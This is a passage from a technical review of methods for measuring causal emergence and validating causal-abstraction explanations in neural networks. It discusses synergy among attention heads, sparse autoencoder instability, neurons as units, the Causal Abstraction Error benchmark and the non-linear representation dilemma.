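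The researchers also measured each connection separately while the whole layer received random values, then subtracted the sum of these measurements from the joint EI. Like Psi, the difference can be positive for parity (1 bit if one output gives the parity of two binary inputs) and negative for copies (−2 bits if three outputs copy the same input). Mattsson and colleagues found a larger difference in the digit networks than in the iris networks and attributed it to the harder task, but the two kinds of network also had layers of different widths. They did not group neurons in either kind, so they did not measure causal emergence.

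### Three directions in a recurrent network

*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) describes a network whose *reservoir* of 500 units has fixed random connections. A trained layer compresses the reservoir's activity into ten numbers, which the network uses to predict the next step of a simulated chaotic system. The micro-units are the 500 reservoir units, and the macro-variable V keeps only the three directions in which the ten numbers vary most.

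They calculated Psi with a correction that adds back the information shared by pairs of units. It was negative throughout training. It fell for about ten passes through the data and then rose, completing half of the rise by about the fortieth pass. When the researchers scrambled the training target in time, or took it from a different sequence, Psi fell in the same way but did not recover. Over the whole of training, networks with the true target gained about 115 nats more than these controls. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

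Most of that gain must come from the terms that Psi subtracts. If V's information about its own future had grown by 115 nats, spread evenly over three directions, V would have to predict each direction to more than sixteen decimal places. The subtracted terms are a sum over 500 units, and the correction covers only the overlap between pairs, so the gain depends heavily on the number of units. Rajpal and Goodman sensibly interpret only the changes in Psi, not its level. Because the reservoir never changes, those changes must come from V and not from the micro-units.

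Three directions were a natural choice here because the simulated systems have three dimensions, but someone analysing the residual stream of a language model does not know in advance how many directions to keep. Rajpal and Goodman also warn that the trend in Psi depends on how finely the data are sampled in time.

### Attention heads and experts

The most extensive measurements in language models use larger units. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between pairs of units, or information that two units carry only in combination. Their procedure has five steps:

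1. Give the model prompts from six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and let it produce 100 tokens in reply to each.
2. At every token, record one number for each attention head, the length of its output vector. In the model with experts, record the length of each expert's output instead.
3. For every pair of units, split the information that their present values carry about their next values into sixteen parts. Keep the synergy that is still synergy at the next token, and the redundancy that is still redundancy.
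4. For each unit, average these two quantities over all the pairs that include it.
5. Rank the units by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, attention heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while heads in early and late layers were mostly redundant. Experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. To test whether the transformer design alone produces this pattern, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training. The pattern was absent in the earliest copies and emerged gradually, so it depends on learning, at least in that model.

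The procedure finds units that hold information jointly, but it involves no macro-variable and does not identify any feature of the whole network that predicts its own future. Riedl and Rosas describe pairwise tests of this kind as measuring a system's *capacity* for emergence.

### What the length of a vector leaves out

Suppose a head outputs one vector when the answer to a question is yes and the opposite vector when it is no. Both vectors have the same length, so the head's recorded value never changes, even though its output encodes the whole answer.

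The recorded length also depends partly on how the model's weights are written. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured each head's output before it passes through the matrix that writes it into the residual stream. Doubling the first number in that output and halving the weights that the matrix applies to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the head's output is (3, 4) at one token and (4, 3) at the next, its length is 5 both times. After the change, the outputs are (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of 7.2 and 8.5, so the unit's length now varies. Measuring the output after the matrix would avoid this. The problem does not affect experts, because their outputs are already in the coordinates of the residual stream.

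Using experts as micro-units raises a different difficulty, because an expert has no output for tokens that the router sends elsewhere. If an analyst records zeros for those tokens, the data will mainly reflect the router's choices.

Measuring synergy only between pairs of heads misses information carried jointly by larger groups. For example, if only the parity of three heads predicts something, every pair has zero synergy. The final ranking is also relative, so even a network with hardly any synergy would have a most synergistic quarter.

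### How much depends on the definition of redundancy

Analysts must define redundancy before they can separate it from synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used a definition that takes the smaller contribution separately for each outcome and then averages. But Riedl and Rosas report that the same study used minimum mutual information, the rule Sas and colleagues used to correct Psi.

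The minimum rule can give misleading results here. Suppose the lengths of two heads' outputs vary independently, and each carries *a* bits about its own next value and none about the other's. The pair has no joint information, but solving the equations for the sixteen parts under the minimum rule gives 2*a* bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values in other parts to balance the total. Unrelated heads that fluctuate smoothly can therefore look synergistic. The underlying flaw, which Riedl and Rosas note, is that the rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources.

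If this explains the middle-layer pattern, training still produces the pattern, but it reflects persistent, independent heads rather than heads that integrate information. Pairing each head's data with data from other heads on *different* prompts would test this. Such pairs cannot interact, so the middle layers should no longer stand out.

### Whether the ranking matters to the model

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues have separate evidence that their ranking is meaningful. Removing units from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of units reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random units or to the most redundant ones. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when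 it updated only the other half or a random half. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These results make it unlikely that the ranking is noise. But the ranking follows depth closely, and the random units came from all layers, so the comparison cannot rule out that middle-layer heads matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. Choosing the random units from the same layers as the synergistic ones would separate the two explanations.

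Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues varied the model family, the task and the type of unit. Riedl and Rosas cite the agreement between heads and experts as an example of a result that holds across units. This agreement is encouraging, but the experts came from one model and the heads from others, so the comparison cannot separate differences due to the units from differences due to the models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no results for other ways of summarizing a unit's output, other time steps or other definitions of redundancy. They acknowledge that summarizing an output by the length of its vector is a simplification and that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways. They count each new token as one step, but one could also count each layer. They also left out MLP neurons, which account for a large share of a model's parameters.

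### Features learned by a second network

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Some researchers expected these features to be the true units of a language model. The emergence studies above did not use them, and the evidence on their stability suggests that any emergence result based on them would depend on which autoencoder the analyst trained.

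In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. The newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than an older design. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

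The units found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that smaller autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture. By training another autoencoder on the features of a large one, they also found that many of those features break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Neither size therefore gives a set of units that is both complete and elementary. They suggest that researchers either look for units by another method or choose the size that suits their task.

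Suppose, for example, that a property V of a text is present half the time and never changes from one step to the next. If a short list of features has one that records V, that feature carries the full bit of information about V's future, so Psi is 0. In a longer list, two features might split V, each active in a different half of the cases where V is present. Each then carries only 0.31 bits about V's future, and Psi rises to 0.38. As more features split V, Psi approaches 0.5. An analyst could therefore create apparent emergence by training a larger autoencoder on the same model.

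The instability is partly systematic. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable features from different runs tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces, as if each run had produced different axes for the same subspace.

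If so, the subspace is a better candidate for a unit than any single feature in it. The choice of measure would then also matter, because rotating the axes can change Psi but leaves EI unchanged when the analyst sets the inputs with equal Gaussian variance. EI might therefore agree across autoencoders even where Psi did not, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not test either measure.

### The case for neurons

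MLP neurons have an advantage as units over directions in the residual stream, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own input. Replacing the neurons with mixtures of them would therefore generally give a different network. The residual stream has no fixed axes. Apart from details of how the model normalizes it, rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the outputs.

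Many researchers nevertheless moved away from using neurons as units because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

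In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis that also covers language models.

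Other recent work on language models has reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

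In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts. It promotes the word "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with writing a Gospel. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation.

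The multiplier can be negative, so it matters whether an analyst records its sign. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron *poles* have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Recording only the size of a neuron's output, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did for heads, would merge the two poles and could mix two different jobs.

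The reply by inneratom-ai raises a problem of scale. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the most active neurons at each token in one model, about 8 per cent of those in the experts that the router chose, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Having more active units adds terms to subtract when calculating Psi and greatly increases the number of partitions to search.

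This work gives good reason to prefer neurons to arbitrary directions within an MLP, but it does not show that neurons are the right micro-units for measuring emergence. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, even though each is readable. A measure of emergence should determine whether the group does anything that its members do not, and being able to read each neuron does not settle that. The evidence on MLP neurons also does not apply to attention heads, which have a different function.

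### Reporting the choice of units

Riedl and Rosas accept that no theory determines what counts as a part. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer. They ask researchers to justify their choice of parts, macro-variable and time step, and to repeat the analysis with at least one alternative for each. They also recommend using a second definition of redundancy from a different family, since the two may give different results.

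The amount of synergy in an AND gate with two random inputs depends on how synergy is defined. Together, the inputs carry 0.81 bits of information about the output. Under the minimum rule, 0.50 bits of this are synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a stricter definition, which gives 0.31 bits because it counts only what someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone.

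A full information decomposition becomes impractical with six or more variables. Riedl and Rosas suggest that researchers could instead group attention heads into a few functional modules and compute the decomposition exactly. This would capture joint effects among several modules, which pairwise methods miss. But the result would depend on how researchers group the heads (the macro-partition) as well as on the units.

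The best-checked example uses whole language models as units. In a study by Riedl, ten agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low. With the group's error as the macro-variable, Psi was significantly above zero. Riedl tried three targets for the information measures and two definitions of redundancy, but always used the agents as the units.

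None of these studies varies both the micro-units and the macro-partition within one trained network. DeepSeek V2 Lite would be a good starting point because it has both heads and experts. A researcher could record both on the same prompts, group each kind once by layer and once by similarity of behaviour, and compare the four results.

| Study | Micro-units and what is recorded | Macro-variable | Measure | Checks and variations |
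|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattsson and colleagues | Neurons, each sorted into bins | None; joint state of a whole layer | EI between layers; joint EI minus the sum over single connections | 8 to 64 bins for single connections; three activation functions; three training runs per task |
| Rajpal and Goodman | 500 reservoir units | Three main directions of a trained layer | Psi, corrected for overlap between pairs | Two control targets; noisy inputs; 20 repeated ensembles |
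| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Heads or experts, each reduced to the length of its output | None; unit scores averaged by layer | Persistent synergy and redundancy in pairs | Several model families; heads and experts in different models; training checkpoints; removal of units |
| Riedl's study, as Riedl and Rosas describe it | Ten language-model agents, each recorded by its guesses | The group's error, among other targets | Psi and pairwise synergy | Three targets; two definitions of redundancy; randomized instructions to the agents |

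## Tests against systems whose higher-level description is known

Nobody knows the correct higher-level description of a trained language model, so nobody can check whether a description with a high emergence score is correct. Engineered systems allow such a check, because their designers know what the parts do. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience in this way on a microprocessor that they could observe completely, and the methods failed to recover its known organisation.

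Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) recall that failure in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* and build a broader test from ten simulated systems. For each system, they provide a macro-description that specialists accept and several deliberately broken versions of it, then compare how well more than thirty metrics tell them apart.

### Intervening at two levels

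The standard of correctness in these tests is *causal abstraction*, which relates a micro-model to a macro-model through a map from micro-states to macro-states. The macro-model is valid if intervening on the micro-model, letting it run and coarse-graining the outcome always gives the same result as coarse-graining the intervention first and carrying it out on the macro-model.

One of the ten systems is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Its micro-model gives a voltage for every point in the circuit. Its macro-model has two binary inputs and two binary outputs, the sum and the carry. The map converts voltages between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 to 1. If the experimenter sets both inputs of the macro-model to 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1. To do the same in the micro-model, the experimenter can set the inputs to 4.7 and 5.2 volts, or any other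 pair in the upper range, and the output voltages must again map to a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. If the result depended on the pair, the macro-intervention would be ambiguous in Eberhardt and Lee's sense. One broken macro-model computes the sum with OR instead of XOR, so it is wrong only when both inputs are 1.

For a Markov chain whose macro-matrix comes from averaging, this condition is the same as lumpability.

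### The ten systems and their broken versions

| System | Micro-model | Macro-model | Deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Wrong temperature exponent; density too high; temperature too low |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast; movement on a grid; random births; ageing; noise; grid, random births and ageing together |
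| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | No diffusion; noise |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast; noise |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Ising model, a rigid grid of spins | Coupling doubled; noise |
| Compiled transformer | Network activations | Program that ranks tokens | Ranks reversed; noise |
| Gene network | Six cells with several gene levels | Wg signal in one cell switches on Fz in its neighbours | Wrong cells; rule reversed; noise |
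| Two-bit adder | Single wires | Arithmetic on whole numbers | OR for XOR; internal carry inverted, then corrected; noise |
| Half-adder | Voltages | Logic gates | OR for XOR; noise |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0, in each of three pairings of levels |

The benchmark's selection is wide, but it tests macro-models much more than groupings. Of the 28 broken versions, only one changes the map, by linking the macro-variable in the gene network to cells that are not neighbours of the signalling cell. Eight others only add random noise to the micro-model. In four of the systems, the simulator already outputs the macro-variables, such as pressure or population size, and the map leaves them unchanged. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how to find a good partition among many bad ones.

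### Which metrics failed

Méloux and colleagues rescaled the metrics to run from 0 to 1. A good metric had to give a valid description an error of at most 0.10 and a broken description an error of at least 0.15.

Many metrics failed because they apply to few systems. Those that compare whole trajectories ran only on the predator-prey system. One metric requires a finite list of discrete states, and two that measure sensitivity to a model's parameters gave no score for most systems. Other metrics ran on many systems but assigned high errors to valid descriptions. These included scores based on the information bottleneck, which trades compression against predictive information, and Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among the inputs. Méloux and colleagues caution that they computed the Sobol indices from too few samples in several systems. Some metrics were usually right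 when they marked a description as broken but missed many broken ones.

Metrics based on causal abstraction separated valid from broken descriptions best, and covered the most systems. The test's design partly guarantees this, because it counts a description as valid if it is a causal abstraction, which favors metrics that measure departures from causal abstraction. The more useful finding is that agreement between outputs, though far easier to measure, is a poor substitute.

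### The Causal Abstraction Error

The metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE), measures the discrepancy directly:

CAE = average of D(macro-model's result, coarse-grained micro-model's result)

D is any measure of the difference between two results, and the average is over randomly sampled interventions. In the top-down version, the analyst samples a macro-intervention and then a micro-intervention that realizes it. In the bottom-up version, the analyst samples a micro-intervention and translates it into a macro-intervention. Each intervention may set several variables at once. For the half-adder with the OR error, CAE is 0.25 if the analyst always sets both inputs and D is 1 whenever the sum is wrong.

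Six small experiments compare CAE with *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), a metric developed for neural networks. To calculate IIA, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies the internal state that represents one variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output matches the macro-model's output after the same swap. Each flawed description in the table gives the right output when there is no intervention but can give the wrong one after an intervention.

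| What the micro-model does | What the flawed description claims | Intervention that exposes it | CAE | CAE, mapped variables only | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply changes the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Vary the food | yes | no | no |
| y = m OR (p XOR q) | y = m; p and q do nothing | Set p and q to different values | yes | no | no |
| m = 2x, y = m + 3 | m = 3x, y = 2m/3 + 3 | Set m | yes | yes | no |
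| m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Set m | yes | yes | yes |
| y is on if m ≥ 2; m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is on if m ≥ 1 | Set m to 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | Set m | yes | yes | no |

("Yes" means that the metric's scores for the valid and flawed descriptions differed significantly over 100 runs.)

The third experiment shows that a description's validity can depend on the choice of map. If the experimenter sets m to 6, y is 9 in the micro-model and 7 in the flawed description, but the flawed description would be valid if the map multiplied m by 1.5. Likewise, the adder with the inverted carry would be valid under a map that swapped 0 and 1 for that wire. In both cases the error lies in the combination of macro-model and map, so an analyst who is free to change the map can remove it.

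About thirty interventions were also enough for CAE to expose most of the broken descriptions, though the gas needed more. For the compiled transformer, Méloux and colleagues tested a wrong program that fails only when the first token is the smallest. This happens less often in longer sequences, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to sequence length, at roughly 2.5 per token. Exposing an explanation that fails in one case out of a thousand would take thousands of interventions.

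The gas shows how CAE behaves when a description is only approximately right. At low density, the error in predicting pressure is 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the particles and their attraction. As density rises, the ideal gas law gets worse first, and eventually both fail almost completely. Méloux and colleagues call the van der Waals equation slightly more faithful in most conditions at low density, but their figures support this only for pressure. Its error is higher than the ideal gas law's for volume (0.052 against 0.040) and temperature (0.044 against 0.028). With ten samples per figure, differences this small may be due to chance.

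### Variables that the description leaves out

The first two experiments in the table show why the analyst has to test *unmapped* variables, the parts of the micro-model that the macro-description leaves out. An analyst who leaves out a part assumes that it has no effect, and explanations of neural networks usually leave out most of the network. CAE tests this assumption by setting the unmapped variables to random values in some of the samples. If the output changes, the error rises. In the food supply experiment, the score was near 0 without this test and near 1 with it.

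The evidence for the test comes almost entirely from those two constructed cases, because only the gene network among the ten larger systems clearly has unmapped variables. (The appendices are inconsistent about whether the two-bit adder has any.) The test can also make a valid description harder to distinguish from an invalid one. In the experiment where m never naturally equals 1, random changes to the unmapped variables raised the valid description's error too, so CAE needed more samples.

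In both adders, the wires between the gates belong to no macro-variable, but setting them at random would disrupt the sum. Méloux and colleagues therefore label these wires "internal" and exempt them. This is correct for a circuit whose design is known, but in a trained network the analyst would have to decide which neurons are internal steps of the explanation and which are irrelevant to it, and could protect a bad explanation by exempting too many.

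### Valid descriptions and stronger ones

The thirty-odd metrics do not include EI, CP or Psi. Méloux and colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi only as background. Neither the weak results for information-theoretic metrics nor the good results for causal metrics are therefore evidence for or against EI. No one has yet tested whether a search for the highest EI or CP would select the accepted description in these ten systems.

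EI cannot replace a test of validity. In the gene network, the correct rule is that an active Wg signal switches Fz on, and one broken version reverses it. Both rules are deterministic and give each cause its own effect, so both have an EI of 1 bit. An analyst who derives the macro-matrix from the micro-matrix cannot make that mistake, but can still choose a bad grouping. Applying CAE to two of the earlier Markov chains shows that either validity or causal strength can be high without the other. Here D is the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The analyst sets all macro-states (top-down) or all micro-states (bottom-up) equally often.

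| Grouping | Change in EI (bits) | CAE, top-down | CAE, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state chain, abc\|d | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-state chain, abcd | 0.81 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-state chain, ad\|b\|c | 0.81 to 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Ten-state chain, two noisy states merged | 2.60 to 2.67 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The single group abcd is valid but has no causal strength. The merged pair in the ten-state chain is stronger by EI but invalid. Its CAE is still within the 0.10 that Méloux and colleagues allow for a valid description, because the other eight states are exact and bring down the average error. The largest single error is 0.5. Some earlier metrics for causal abstraction used this worst-case error, which would rule out this grouping but is harder to estimate from samples. The sampling direction also matters, since ad|b|c exceeds the 0.15 threshold for a broken description only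 in the bottom-up version.

The natural procedure is to discard invalid partitions first and compare the causal strength of the rest, as Hoel did in 2025.

### Matching any algorithm to a network

CAE evaluates a map that someone has supplied. As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent an analyst from devising a map so complicated that any macro-model passes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go in neural networks. Their map first converts all the activations in a layer into new coordinates, using any one-to-one function. It then assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable of a proposed algorithm. Under five assumptions, some map of this kind gives a perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task:

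1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activation leads the network to that output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own and leave a spare one in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

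The assumptions are mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs a map that works much like an enormous lookup table. When an experimenter swaps coordinates between two runs, the result is usually a combination that no real input produces, so the map can assign it to any unused activation. There are only countably many such combinations, but uncountably many activations lead to each output. The map can therefore assign every combination to an unused activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself then carries out the algorithm, the match provides no information about the network.

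Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map to test whether such a map, already proved to exist, could be found in practice. The simplest uses individual neurons, the second rotates (or reflects) the axes of the activation space, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can bend that space. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and answered yes if both pairs matched or both differed, and no if only one pair matched. Rotated axes matched the expected algorithm well in early layers and much less well in the third layer, which would normally suggest where the network stores the intermediate results. The non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer, so it gave no such indication of location. Even in an untrained network, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the non-linear map scored more than 80 per cent.

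The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the non-linear map also reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, at every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models violate its fifth assumption.

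Another experiment is closer to a test with a known answer. The statement "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the two forms have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute the intermediate steps of the first form in its second layer, and another to compute those of the second form. When they used single neurons or rotated axes, the right algorithm scored almost perfectly in each network, while the other scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. When they used the non-linear map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. The simple maps had an advantage because the training had placed the intermediate steps in particular neurons, which ordinary training may not do.

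### Simpler maps and new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps. A linear map is a sensible restriction if an analyst has independent reason to think that a network represents the relevant features as directions in activation space. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say that they cannot justify it formally, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model. Some networks also appear to store information non-linearly, for example by arranging the days of the week in a circle, so a purely linear analysis could miss an algorithm that the network really uses.

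Analysts can instead report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. As the language model trained, the complexity needed to match it perfectly fell, until maps with only one or two non-linear layers were enough. That change is more informative than any single score, but it doesn't show how much complexity is too much. Earlier research on *probes*, small models that decode information from a network's activations, didn't settle that question either.

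Testing the map on new names gives a clearer result. The main experiment with names tested the map on new sentences that reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. These maps had apparently memorised facts about particular names, which an untrained model cannot connect to a general rule. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did fairly well.

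Testing on new examples of the same kind may also fail to expose a bad match. The untrained network that compared vectors reached 80 per cent on fresh vectors, and the two equivalent logical forms both scored almost perfectly on fresh examples. However, the flexible maps did not always succeed. An algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples its accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore concerns which maps exist, and researchers may not be able to train them.

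The same precautions apply to searches for causal emergence that learn their coarse-graining map, as Yang and colleagues do with their encoder. Repeating the search on an untrained network would show how much emergence the map can produce by itself.

### Several explanations of one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation instead of relying on a search.

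They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. Many did so without error, and for each circuit they found several consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They then started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its internal variables. They tried only two algorithms. Both had perfect IIA, and each matched the network in several places. Because the candidates were groups of neurons, these matches didn't require bending or rotating the activation space.

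The explanations conflict because they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a given neuron represents something different under each description. Independently trained sparse autoencoders raise a similar doubt about features. A network with two binary inputs is an extreme case, because an experimenter has only four possible inputs for separating rival explanations. A larger task allows more tests, but a larger network also has many more candidate explanations.

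Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to accept that explanations need not be unique, provided they predict what the network does and how it reacts to changes. This suits an engineer who wants to control the network, but not someone who claims to have found the one level at which it works. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, or to require explanations to pass several kinds of test. CAE is stricter than IIA because it can check intermediate variables and unmapped neurons as well as outputs, so it might eliminate some rival explanations. The 2026 benchmark does not settle whether it would, because its only neural network is the compiled transformer, whose program the researchers wrote themselves.
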